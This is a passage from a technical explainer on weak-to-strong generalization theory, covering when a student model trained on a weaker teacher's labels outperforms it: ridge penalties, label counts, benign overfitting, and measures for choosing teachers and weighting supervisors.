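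When the student has more inputs than features, any small enough positive penalty makes it better than the teacher. When it has fewer, it loses part of the teacher's signal because its inputs don't span every direction. It can then outperform the teacher only if the teacher's penalty is far enough below the best value and its own penalty falls within a certain range.

The overfitted teacher from the first section, trained on 380 noisy labels with 400 features, has an error of 1.95, which leaves much room for improvement. In this example, it labels 800 inputs for a student with the same features.

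| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Student with no penalty | 1.95 |
| Student with its best penalty (about 2.1) | 0.75 |
| Student with its best penalty and unlimited weak labels | 0.68 |
| Teacher retrained on its 380 true labels with the best penalty | 0.29 |

The student corrects a good part of the teacher's error, but retraining the teacher with a penalty would correct far more. A penalty applied when training on the original 380 examples shrinks the teacher most in the directions those examples cover poorly. The student learns only from the finished teacher, so it has to shrink signal and noise together.

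Held-out weak labels are as misleading for choosing the penalty as they are for early stopping, and selecting by them would result in no penalty at all. A few true labels would fix this. With a hundred of them, the measured squared error would be about 2.05 ± 0.29 for the student with no penalty and 0.85 ± 0.12 for the one with the best penalty (both figures include the label noise of 0.1), so the two would be easy to tell apart.

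An overseer who trained the teacher can retrain it. That isn't possible when the teacher is a person, so correcting the labels afterwards may be the only option.

Moniri and Hassani also found a way for a student to beat a perfectly tuned teacher. They suppose that pretraining has given the student one direction that correlates with the correct weights, and that the student's penalty barely affects this direction. With the settings from their simulations (500 features, 2,000 examples for each model and a noise variance of 1), the best teacher has an excess error of 0.24. According to their formula, the student never beats the teacher if its learned direction has no correlation with the truth, but it can reach an excess error of 0.22 with a correlation of 0.68 and 0.17 with a correlation of 0.89.

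With equal variances and an ordinary ridge penalty, a student can't beat a well-tuned teacher. Giving the student a little relevant knowledge is a small change to the model, but it makes beating the teacher possible. A large pretrained student would very likely have such knowledge.

### When the number of labels does the regularizing

A student may not need a penalty to outperform its teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Zeinalpour and Najafi study a teacher and student with the same features, no ridge penalty and no early stopping. Only the number of weak labels, *m*, limits the student. If *m* is less than the number of features, the student's weights are again a projection of the teacher's, which removes some of the signal and some of the error. High-variance directions survive the projection best, so the student outperforms the teacher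 if more of the signal than of the error lies in those directions.

With equal variances, the projection shrinks both equally. Zeinalpour and Najafi conclude that the student can't beat the teacher in that case, which is right for any teacher that does better than always predicting zero. The overfitted teacher above does worse than that, which is why its minimum-norm student beat it in the first section.

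When the variances follow a power law, whether the student beats the teacher depends on the exponent α, which sets how steeply they fall. If α is between 1 and 2, the student beats the teacher in the limit when *m* is any fixed fraction of the number of features. If α is between 2 and about 2.4, that fraction has to exceed a threshold. The simulations used 400 features and a teacher trained on 200 noisy labels.

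| Variances | Noise variance | Numbers of weak labels for which the student won |
|---|---|---|
| i^(−1.8) | 0.5 | Above about 17 |
| i^(−1.8) | 2 | All |
| i^(−2.2) | 0.5 | Above about 38 |
| i^(−2.2) | 2 | 1 or 2, and again above about 29 |

All of these ranges end at 400, where the student copies the teacher exactly.

In the last row, the one-stage formula gives the teacher an error of about 4.1, while the null error, from always predicting zero, is about 1.5. A student with one or two labels makes predictions close to zero, which is enough to beat this teacher. The high-noise rows are therefore weak evidence about useful supervision. The low-noise rows are more informative because their teachers do better than predicting zero.

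These gains are constant-factor improvements, consistent with the table of exponents. An interpolating student can outperform an interpolating teacher at every sample size and still have an error that never falls to zero.

Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model gives the student more units than the teacher. In one of their examples there are 400 input coordinates, of which 20 carry the signal. The teacher has 16 random features and learns from unlimited noise-free data. The student has 320 random features and no penalty. Their formulas give the following outcomes as weak labels accumulate:

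- With fewer than about 45 labels, the student does worse than the teacher.
- Between about 45 and 143 it does better.
- From there to about 649 it does worse again. This range includes a double-descent peak at 320.
- Beyond 649 it does better, however many labels it gets.

Simulations agreed with the theory except close to the peak. In the first of the two ranges where weak labels beat true labels, the scarcity of labels filters out the teacher's errors. In the second, the student's limited width filters them out, and extra labels only reduce the random variation in the student's weights.

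This pattern would make a pilot study misleading. An overseer who increased the number of weak labels from 100 to 300 would see the student go from better than the teacher to worse, and might conclude that more weak labels do harm. Increasing the number to 700 would reverse this result. Zeinalpour and Najafi think the harmful half of the pattern matches a 2025 distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that language models trained on too many teacher-labelled examples overfitted to the teacher and lost their advantage over it. But those models were trained with feature learning and a different loss, and similar curves are only weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A direct test would vary the number of labels and the student's width separately, and check whether the harmful range moves when the width changes.

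## A near-random teacher and a student that overfits it

A student that fits every weak label exactly, mistakes included, can still be better than its teacher. Some of the students in the last section were, because they had few labels or few features. A student with a great many features can also do better, because it can fit the teacher's mistakes in a way that hardly affects its predictions on new inputs. Fitting wrong labels exactly while still predicting well on new inputs is called benign overfitting. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) uses it to construct an extreme case in which the teacher is barely better than a coin toss and the student is almost always right.

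### Where the wrong labels go

A minimum-norm student is trained on 1,000 labelled examples. Ten of its feature directions have variance 1 and contain all of the signal. Another 100,000 directions have variance 0.001 each.

The student can use those weak directions to memorise training examples. The part of an input that lies in them has a squared length of about 100, but the dot product of two different inputs' weak parts is typically only about 0.3. To raise its prediction on one training example by 1, the student can add a hundredth of that example's weak part to its weights, which changes its prediction on a new input by about 0.003. If it fits random label noise of size σ this way on a thousand examples, the changes to its prediction on a new input partly cancel and add up to about 0.1σ, a squared error of about 0.01σ².

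The ten strong directions also absorb noise, adding about σ² × 10/1,000 = 0.01σ² to the error. The error formula from the first section gives an exact total of 0.018σ². Even if the labels contained as much noise as signal, fitting all the noise would add error equal to less than 2% of the null error. The student also loses a little under 1% of the signal, because the weak directions act as a ridge penalty.

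This works only with a very large number of weak directions. If the same total variance were spread over 2,000 directions instead of 100,000, the weak parts of different inputs would overlap much more, and fitting the noise would add about σ² to the error.

### The effective-rank condition

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out the general condition. List the variances from largest to smallest and set aside the first *k* as the strong directions. Two quantities, called effective ranks, measure how many directions are left:

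r_k = (Σ λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ λᵢ)² / (Σ λᵢ²)

The sums run over all directions after the *k*-th. If the remaining variances are equal, both quantities are simply the number of remaining directions, and if a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest *k* for which r_k is at least a certain constant times the number of examples *n*. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds

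σ² × (k*/n + n/R_k*)

to the error. In the example k* is 10 and R_k* is 100,000, so the two terms are the two contributions of 0.01 above. Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of problems benign if three ratios shrink to zero as *n* grows:

- r₀/n, so that the weak directions don't shrink the signal away.
- k*/n, so that there are few strong directions for the number of examples.
- n/R_k*, so that there are far more weak directions than examples.

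The first and third requirements are hard to satisfy together, because there must be very many weak directions but their total variance must be modest. If the spectrum stays fixed as the number of examples grows, hardly any spectrum satisfies both. Variances that fall off as a power law, i^(−α) with α above 1, always fail, while variances proportional to 1/(i × (log i)^β) succeed if β is above 1. Many more spectra work if the number of features grows faster than the number of examples. Even a steeply falling spectrum can then become benign when every direction has a small extra variance.

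Bartlett and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't cover neural networks, even in the kernel regime, because it assumes the features are linear combinations of independent variables. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether overfitting is benign can also depend heavily on whether the data are Gaussian, for instance when the student picks the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values.

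### A teacher barely better than chance

In Wu and Sahai's model, the true label is the sign of an input's coordinate along one strong direction. The teacher trains on *n* true labels, then gives yes-or-no labels to n^u fresh inputs, with *u* above 1. The student trains on the teacher's labels. Both models fit their labels exactly with minimum-norm weights.

The student has n^p features. Of these, n^r are strong, with variance n^(p − h), and the rest are weak, with variance of about 1. (Wu and Sahai write *h* as q + r.) The teacher has the same two-level structure with its own values p_T, r_T and h_T. Its strong and weak features are subsets of the student's strong and weak features, respectively, so the student could copy the teacher perfectly, including its errors. The student's advantage is that the strong features stand out more in its representation than in the teacher's.

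As *n* grows, according to the theorem, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if

u > h_T − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2h)

and 50% if *u* is below that value. The teacher's own accuracy approaches 50% if 2h_T > p_T + 1. The theorem also requires h_T > 1, u < h and u < (p + 1 + h − h_T)/2, so it covers only a limited range of weak-label counts.

Suppose the teacher has 100,000 true labels, p_T = 1.6, r_T = 0.2 and h_T = 1.4, and the student has p = 2, r = 0.2 and h = 1.4.

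| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Strong features | 10 | 10 |
| Variance of each strong feature | 10 | 1,000 |
| Variance of each weak feature | 1 | 1 |

Here 2h_T is 2.8 and p_T + 1 is 2.6, so the teacher is in the random-guessing phase. The minimum in the student's condition is 0.2, so the threshold is u = 1.2, or a million weak labels. The theorem also requires u < h, which limits it to fewer than 10 million weak labels. The ten billion features could be the gradient features of a language model with 10 billion weights, though that many would be absurd for an output layer.

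The student succeeds because the teacher's labels agree with the truth slightly more often than chance, and this agreement lies along a direction that the student learns quickly. The teacher's mistakes are scattered across many millions of directions, each with only a weak effect on the student, so they don't add up as the agreement does when there are enough labels.

Wu and Sahai simulated teachers trained on 50 true labels and students trained on 50 to about 160 weak labels. The results matched the theory on which settings should work, but accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping. The theorem describes a limit, and 50 examples are far from it. Wu and Sahai also point out that real targets rarely line up with a principal direction. When a target doesn't, they expect accuracy to move between intermediate levels.

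They also tried a student that averages the examples with each label, which resembles stopping gradient descent after a few steps. It did significantly better than the student that fitted everything. So even here, the student has its advantage despite overfitting, not because of it.

The student should start to imitate its teacher once it has many more weak labels than features. Wu and Sahai also expect imitation with fewer labels if the teacher's errors lie along directions of intermediate variance for the student, a case that a two-level model leaves out.

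### Errors the student has no feature for

A simpler example comes from Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The correct answer y is a Gaussian number with variance 1. The teacher's one useful feature is a blurred version of it,

√0.6 × y + √0.4 × ζ

where ζ is random and unrelated to y. The student's one useful feature is y itself. Both models also have a very large number of tiny noise features.

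The teacher's best prediction is √0.6 times its feature, or 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error is 0.4² + 0.49², or 0.4. The student trains on these predictions and fits them almost exactly. It fits the 0.6y part with its useful feature. It has no useful feature for ζ, so it memorises the ζ part with its noise features, and this memorised part has almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. The student's prediction on a new input is therefore about 0.6y, and its error is 0.4², or 0.16.

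Memorising is this harmless only if the number of noise features is much larger than the square of the number of examples, so a thousand examples would require well over a million noise features. The student in this example also has a perfect feature for the task, whereas Wu and Sahai's student has to find the right direction among ten strong ones and billions of weak ones.

### Right signs, wrong sizes

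This student's error of 0.16 is the square of the teacher's 0.4 and is above the quadratic limit, which is 0.126 for such a teacher. Wu and Sahai's near-perfect student doesn't break the limit either, because the limit applies to squared error, not accuracy.

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, give formulas for both measures. Scale the truth to variance 1. Let S, the survival, be the multiple of the truth that a model's prediction contains, and let C, the contamination, be the standard deviation of everything else in the prediction. For Gaussian features,

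squared error = (1 − S)² + C²

share of wrong signs = 1/2 − arctan(S/C)/π

A small squared error requires S near 1 and C near 0, but accurate signs only require S to be much larger than C, even if both are small. The last four rows of this table are estimates for the worked example with 100,000 true labels.

| Model | S | C | Squared error | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 times the truth | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0% |
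| The same with a little noise | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 3% |
| Xue and colleagues' teacher | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Xue and colleagues' student | 0.60 | 0 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Near-random teacher | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.99 | 42% |
| Its student, 100,000 weak labels | 0.002 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 33% |
| Its student, 1 million | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.96 | 16% |
| Its student, 10 million | 0.098 | 0.032 | 0.82 | 10% |

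The last student's squared error is slightly below the quadratic limit for its teacher, about 0.87. The limit doesn't cover teachers that give only hard labels.

At these sizes, "random guessing" means 58% accuracy and "near-perfect" means 90%. The student is also well ahead of its teacher with 100,000 weak labels, where the theorem predicts random guessing in the limit. This prediction of failure looks too pessimistic, because its threshold doesn't depend on p_T, although the teacher's accuracy does. With p = 2, h = 1.6, p_T = 1.6 and h_T = 1.2, the teacher is nearly perfect in the limit, and n^1.3 true labels would make the student nearly perfect too. Yet the theorem implies that n^1.3 of the teacher's almost identical labels would leave the student guessing. The survival and contamination formulas give a lower threshold, so the theorem's prediction of success still stands.

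Even without a weak teacher, a model can predict signs accurately while its squared error is large. In one of Muthukumar and colleagues' settings, a model is trained on 529 examples with 12,167 features, 23 of which are strong. By their limiting theorem, the squared error is small if the strong features have more than about 23 times the variance of the others, while accurate signs require only about 5 times the variance. Between those values, the model's squared error is close to that of always predicting zero, but nearly all its yes-or-no answers are right.

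They also show that the choice of training loss can stop mattering. With more than about 10 n log n equal-variance features, where n is the number of training examples, the minimum-norm fit to the labels is very likely to be the same classifier that long training with logistic loss leads to. For 1,000 examples, that takes about 70,000 features. Results about squared-loss training can therefore apply to the losses normally used for classification.

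The right measure for an overseer depends on how its scores are used. A filter that blocks code whenever the score is negative needs only the sign to be correct, and a reward model that ranks answers gives the same ranking if all its scores shrink by the same factor. But a system that acts only when a score exceeds some fixed value would hardly ever act on the scores of a student like the one in the first row.

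### Networks that fit noisy labels

Real networks that fit noisy labels usually have higher error as a result, and more training data doesn't eliminate the excess. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sort learning methods by what happens to their error on noisy data as the training set grows. The error can approach the best possible value (benign), level off at a worse but finite value (tempered), or rise to the level of random guessing in classification and without limit in regression (catastrophic).

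In kernel regression with no penalty, the covariance spectrum determines how harmful overfitting is. Overfitting is catastrophic if the variances fall off faster than any power law, as they do for the Gaussian kernel, and tempered if they follow a power law i^(−α). In the tempered case, the lasting error from fitted noise is (α − 1)σ², which matches the value of about σ² for α = 2 in the first section. A fixed ridge penalty makes the fit benign. The largest variances in the pretrained vision networks mentioned earlier followed power laws, so tempered overfitting is the natural prediction for an unpenalised linear head on such features.

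Mallinar and colleagues then trained image networks on data with randomly flipped labels. When a large ResNet was trained to tell animals from vehicles and fitted every label, its error on correctly labelled test images remained substantial as the training set grew. Across their classification experiments, the share of wrong answers was close to the share of flipped labels. If that held for the code reviewers who mislabel one change in five, a model that memorised their labels would also be wrong about one time in five. Networks did much better when training was stopped at the best moment, and on house-number images their error approached zero with more data, even with many flipped labels.

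These findings don't contradict Bartlett and colleagues, because Mallinar and colleagues hold the task and its dimension fixed as examples accumulate, while most proofs of benign overfitting let the dimension grow too. In their kernel results, overfitting also becomes more benign as the input dimension *d* rises, and the excess error is proportional to 1/*d* for standard ReLU networks in the kernel regime. Fine-tuning a model with billions of weights on a few thousand labels might be closer to the benign case. The image datasets were of moderate size at most, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether some networks overfit benignly.

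Random flips also do less harm than a teacher's mistakes. The errors that Burns and colleagues' reward-model students copied were systematic and probably lay in directions that the students learn easily, where benign overfitting does not make errors harmless.

### Language models trained on wrong labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes three language models on reviews labelled positive or negative, with some of the labels flipped. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on correctly labelled test reviews.

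| Model | No labels flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 8.7 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 5.6 | 9.3 | 18.4 | 42.3 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 5.9 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 14.9 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, all three models had less than half the error rate of their labels. Only Qwen2, with 40% flipped, did as badly as the pattern in Mallinar and colleagues' image networks would suggest. Small differences in the table mean little, since Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none. In question answering, its score dropped from 86 to 52 when 30% of the training answers were wrong, but only to 74 when 40% were.

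Low test error doesn't prove that overfitting was benign, because a model that never fitted the wrong labels would have low test error too. An overseer who has corrected a sample of the training labels can tell which happened by checking how often the model reproduces the original mistakes in that sample.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes an experiment that did measure this, using language models trained on arithmetic problems, some of which were labelled with wrong answers. By the end of training, the models gave the wrong answers to nearly all the mislabelled problems but the right answers to nearly all new ones, so the overfitting was benign. Earlier in training, by step 4,000, they had solved about 100% of the mislabelled problems correctly, before memorising the wrong answers.

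*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found a less favourable pattern, also in arithmetic. With about 80% of the labels wrong, models could still learn the correct rule internally, but fitting the wrong labels suppressed it in their outputs. Very early in training, they often memorised wrong labels faster than right ones, so stopping very early may not always help. Dividing the network into parts showed some promise for recovering the suppressed rule, but memorising and generalising remained deeply entangled within single neurons.

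## Forecasting which language models will surpass their supervisor

In the example of a teacher with a blurred feature, the student copied only the mistakes that its own useful feature could express. Xue and colleagues used this idea to forecast which language models will surpass their supervisor. Their measure compares the features of two pretrained networks, so an overseer can compute it before fine-tuning either one. It has also been tested more broadly on real models than the other theories of weak supervision described so far.

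### From two tables of dot products to a forecast

In the theory, the teacher and the student each train a linear head with a ridge penalty on frozen features. The quantity to forecast is the prediction gap, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling, which is the same network trained on true labels. If the strong ceiling is nearly perfect, the gap is almost the same as the student's error. With small penalties and well-behaved features, the student's error is roughly the gap plus the strong ceiling's error.

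Suppose the student will train on *n* inputs. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Run the inputs through both pretrained networks. From each, keep the principal features, meaning those with enough variance for a sample of this size to represent them accurately.
2. For each network, fill an *n*-by-*n* table with the dot products between the inputs' principal features, and divide by *n*. Call the teacher's table K_w and the student's table K_s.
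3. Compute P_w = K_w(K_w + r_w I)⁻¹ and P_s = K_s(K_s + r_s I)⁻¹. Each *r* is the ridge penalty plus the extra regularization that comes from the many small features left out in step 1.
4. Compute the matrix P_s(I − P_w).

To see what this matrix does, write the true labels as a list y of *n* numbers. Multiplying y by P_w gives roughly what a trained teacher would predict. Along an eigenvector of K_w with eigenvalue κ, the multiplication keeps a share κ/(κ + r_w), so the teacher learns patterns with large eigenvalues and misses those with small ones. The part it misses is (I − P_w)y, and the part of this mistake that the student copies is P_s(I − P_w)y. Xue and colleagues prove that for large samples

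prediction gap ≈ (1/n) × (sum of squares of the entries of P_s(I − P_w)y).

This formula still contains the true labels. To remove them, Xue and colleagues take the worst case over all possible labels. The operator norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any list of numbers, so

prediction gap ≤ C × ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖²

where C is the average squared label. C is the same for every teacher on a given task, and someone who only wants to compare teachers can ignore it. The norm depends on nothing but the inputs and the two networks.

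The worst-case bound can be far above the student's actual error. In the blurred-feature example, the formula with labels gives the actual error, 0.16, but the bound gives 0.4, which equals the teacher's error and so shows no improvement. A second version of the measure, ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖, gives 0.16 when squared. In the experiments, the two versions did about equally well.

### Eight datasets and 200 teachers

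Each experiment kept the student fixed and varied the teacher. Xue and colleagues compared the measure with the student's error under each teacher.

| Task | Student | Teachers | What they trained | Settings of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three physical properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear head | The same for all three datasets |
| Two sets of moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Linear head | The same for both datasets |
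| Science questions, Amazon reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 language models of up to about 800 million parameters | Whole network | Best of 98 combinations for each dataset |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the teachers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was high on all eight datasets, including the five language datasets, even though the theory covers neither the cross-entropy loss used to train on them nor the error measure, which was the share of wrong answers.

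The third experiment matters most to an overseer, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the whole network. It is also where the measure depends most on the researchers' judgement. With no fixed features, Xue and colleagues used the pretrained network's activations from every layer, after finding that last-layer features gave worse results. They also chose how many features count as principal and how large the effective penalties are, and reported the best combination for each dataset. Finding it requires the students' true errors, which an overseer wouldn't have.

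The choice of settings doesn't explain the whole result. Even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6 on all three datasets. If the two quantities were unrelated, the rank correlation across 28 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so 0.6 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. In the second experiment, some settings gave noticeably lower correlations, though most were still positive. The molecular experiment used a single setting throughout, but many of its 150 teachers are similar. They come in three sizes, with 1 to 50 epochs of pretraining, so many differ by only one epoch.

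The measure predicted the student's error better than model size did. Among the smaller language models, it tracked the error closely, while the number of activations and the number of principal features were poor predictors. Some small molecular models trained better students than models twice as wide, probably because they had more pretraining, and the measure reflected this. The teacher's own accuracy would be a harder baseline to beat. It can be estimated by holding back a few of the true labels used to train the teacher, and a more accurate teacher usually trains a better student.

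### A ranking, not an error

A rank correlation measures only how well the scores order the teachers. If the scores and errors are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.6 means that the better of two teachers gets the better score about 71% of the time, and 0.9 means about 86%. To turn a score into an expected error, an overseer would need to know the true errors of several students already trained on the same task.

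The measure also doesn't forecast whether the student will beat its teacher. An excellent teacher can have a low score and leave the student nothing to improve on. Each experiment kept the student fixed, so the results can help in choosing a teacher for a given student, but they don't show which student to trust with a given teacher.

Even the order can be wrong, because the measure does not depend on the task. Suppose the student has ten equally strong features and the true labels depend only on the first.

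- Teacher A has the first nine features and learns them perfectly. It lacks the tenth, so the measure takes its worst possible value of 1. The prediction gap is 0, because the labels don't involve the tenth feature.
- Teacher B has all ten features, but a heavy penalty lets it learn only half of each. The measure is 0.5, and the prediction gap is a quarter of the average squared label.

Someone using the measure would choose B, even though A is the perfect teacher. Such cases may be rare among networks pretrained on similar data, and a network that captures more of the student's features in general will often capture more of those a particular task needs. But the teachers in these experiments differed widely in quality (one of the 22 embedding models just averages word vectors), so the measure might do worse at choosing between two good teachers.

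### Noise that the student averages away

Xue and colleagues' formula is about signal that the teacher misses. But a teacher with every feature it needs can still make mistakes, because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens to those mistakes.

They give the teacher d_w useful feature directions and the student d_s, and assume that either set is enough to express the truth almost exactly. The overlap d_o counts the directions the two have in common, with partly aligned directions counting as fractions. (It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets, though the paper sometimes leaves out the square.) The teacher trains on *n* true labels with noise variance σ², and the student on *N* of the teacher's labels. For Gaussian features and no penalty, the errors due to noise are

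teacher: σ² d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1).

The student's formula follows from how the student fits the teacher's errors. Noise in the true labels gives the teacher a random error of the same average size, σ²/(n − d_w − 1), in each of its d_w directions. In a shared direction, the error is indistinguishable from signal, so the student reproduces it in full, however many weak labels it gets. An error in a direction that only the teacher has acts like random label noise for the student. Least squares with d_s features fits a share d_s/N of random noise, which gives the second term.

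Dong and colleagues illustrate this with car brands. A student that recognises logos can learn from a teacher that identifies brands by body shape. The teacher will misjudge some shapes, but those mistakes have little to do with logos, so they average out over many photographs.

The share d_s/N is correct for the inputs the student trained on, where the theorem measures the student's error. On new inputs, the standard least-squares result gives d_s/(N − d_s − 1) instead. The table gives the student's error as a multiple of the teacher's for a teacher with 200 directions, a student with 100, and 401 true labels, which makes the teacher's error equal to σ².

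| Weak labels | Overlap 10, training inputs | Overlap 10, new inputs | Overlap 90, training inputs | Overlap 90, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The published formula predicts that the student will surpass its supervisor once it has more than 100 weak labels. The student needs more than 201 to do so on new inputs. The difference hardly matters when there are thousands of labels.

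An overseer could also skip the teacher and train the strong model directly on the 401 true labels, which would give an error of 0.33 on this scale. Training on a thousand weak labels gives a lower error when the overlap is 10, but when the overlap is 90, no number of weak labels is enough, and it would be better to train the strong model on the true labels.

This advice seems to contradict Xue and colleagues, whose measure improves when the teacher covers more of the student's features. In the talk *W2S*, Lei, one of Dong's co-authors, separates two explanations of weak-to-strong generalization: the student may have knowledge that its teacher lacks, or it may use the same knowledge more efficiently. The directions that the two models share transmit both the teacher's signal and its noise. Training the teacher on more true labels reduces the noise but can't supply a feature it lacks. Coverage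 should therefore matter more when the teacher is well trained, and a small overlap should matter more when it was trained on few or noisy labels.

### What the experiments say about overlap

Dong and colleagues' simulations match their formulas closely. With noise variance 0.01 and an overlap of 10, the student outperformed both its teacher and the directly trained strong model, given a moderate number of true labels and enough weak ones. With an overlap of 90, it outperformed only the teacher. When the researchers lowered the noise to about the size of the features' approximation errors, the student sometimes did worse than its teacher.

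These simulations confirm the algebra, but they don't represent useful supervision. The target as the paper defines it has a variance of only about 0.0003, roughly a thirtieth of the noise. Always predicting zero would therefore have an error of about 0.0003, and a teacher with 200 directions would need more than 6,500 true labels to do better.

In a test on real data, Dong and colleagues trained linear heads to estimate people's ages from photographs, using a CLIP vision model as the student and five ResNets as teachers. The student tended to recover more of the performance gap when the teacher had more directions than the student and a smaller share of them overlapped with the student's.

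| Teacher | Features in last layer | Useful directions | Estimated overlap with the student | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the student's number of directions (443) times the teacher's, divided by the number of features in the smaller network's last layer (CLIP's has 768). The two networks have layers of different sizes, so Dong and colleagues matched them with a random rotation. The rotation removes any information about which directions the networks really share, so the estimated overlap depends only on the numbers of features and directions, which is why the last column agrees with the estimates.

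The same problem affects a second experiment, on coloured digits with a DINOv2 student. The two ResNets with estimated overlaps below 2 trained better students, in relative terms, than the two with estimates of 6 to 7. But the low-overlap pair has 2,048 features and the other pair has 512, which alone accounts for the difference in the estimates. A fair test would compare the networks' outputs on the same inputs, as Xue and colleagues' tables do.

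Adding noise on purpose gives better evidence for the noise theory. When Dong and colleagues added random errors to the ages or flipped some of the digit labels, the performance gap recovered rose, and the student did better relative to a strong model trained directly on the same noisy labels. Both results follow from the formulas if the student averages away much of the teacher's noise, and neither depends on the overlap estimates.

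### Disagreement between student and teacher

A simpler predictor needs no kernels at all. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, look at how much the trained student disagrees with its teacher. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. For a linear head on good enough features,

teacher's error − student's error = misfit.

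This again follows from the Pythagorean theorem. With plenty of weak labels, the student is the closest point to the teacher among all the functions it can represent. If the truth is one of those functions, the line from teacher to student is at right angles to the line from student to truth. For other convex sets of functions (those that contain every weighted average of their members), the angle can be wider, and the student then gains at least as much as the misfit.

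Unlike Xue and colleagues' measure, the misfit predicts whether a student will surpass its teacher and by how much. An overseer who knows the teacher's error from held-out true labels can subtract the misfit from it to estimate the student's error. But the misfit can be measured only after the student is trained. Charikar and colleagues point out that in Burns and colleagues' earlier language-model experiments, students gained more when they disagreed more with their teachers.

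The identity can fail badly when its conditions don't hold. In the first section, a well-tuned teacher with an error of 0.29 labelled 200 inputs for a minimum-norm student with 400 features. The misfit on new inputs is about 0.36. Subtracting it from the teacher's error gives a student error below zero, but the actual error is 0.65. The student disagrees with its teacher because it had too few labels to learn the teacher's function, so the misfit here doesn't measure improvement.

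More weak labels would cure this, but they don't help if the student's features can't express the whole truth. Li and Cai give the general formula for a student that learns everything it can from unlimited weak labels:

gain = misfit − 2 × (average product of the truth and whatever the student left out of the teacher's labels).

One teacher has a misfit of 1 in both of their indistinguishable worlds from the first section. In one world, the student leaves out part of the truth that it can't represent, and its error rises from 3.25 to 4.25. In the other, it leaves out a mistake, and its error falls from 11.25 to 8.25. An overseer without true labels sees the same disagreement in both worlds.

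### Weighting several supervisors

An overseer often has several sources of weak labels, such as language models acting as judges or a panel of human experts. Li and Cai's main result is that the usual approach of trusting the more accurate sources more can go badly wrong, because a student filters out some supervisors' errors more than others'.

Suppose two supervisors make unrelated errors, and the student's features can express the truth.

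| | Total squared error | Part the student can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor B | 4 | 0.1 |

The combined labels are most accurate when A has a weight of 0.8 and B has a weight of 0.2. A student trained on those labels has an error of 0.64. The student's error is lowest, at 0.09, when A has a weight of 0.09 and B has a weight of 0.91. Even equal weights give the student a lower error, 0.28, than the weights that make the labels most accurate. Li and Cai prove that the student's excess error under those weights can be arbitrarily many times its excess error under the best weights for the student.

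The second column of numbers depends on the truth, so finding the best weights generally takes some true labels. With *m* supervisors and no other assumptions, at most *m* − 1 unknown averages need to be estimated. Each is the average product of the true label and the difference between two candidate students' predictions. For labels of +1 or −1, estimating these averages adds at most (*m* − 1) divided by the number of true labels to the student's expected squared error. With five supervisors and 400 true labels, that error would be within 0.01 of what the best weights would give. The bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has, but it assumes enough unlabelled inputs to compare the candidates' predictions exactly.

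A simpler decision is whether to train a student on a given set of weak labels or to use those labels directly. In Li and Cai's simulations, when all the supervisors were missing the same information, about 100 to 110 true labels were enough to make the right choice for every supervisor 90% of the time, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the information each supervisor was missing was unrelated to what the others were missing, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

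Researchers could also use true labels to train the strong model directly, and Li and Cai work out when this is better than using weak supervisors. The weak supervisors are worth using if there are few true labels compared with the number of directions the target occupies in the strong model's features, and if the best combination of supervisors captures most of the signal. Once true labels are plentiful, direct training does better because even the best combination of supervisors leaves some error.

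These results apply to a student whose predictions are a linear function of its labels, and every experiment in the paper is synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai chose that structure, and they leave open how often real supervisors' errors resemble it. Xue and colleagues already had a fixed student, a few dozen supervisors and true labels to score them with, and a first test on real models would need little more.

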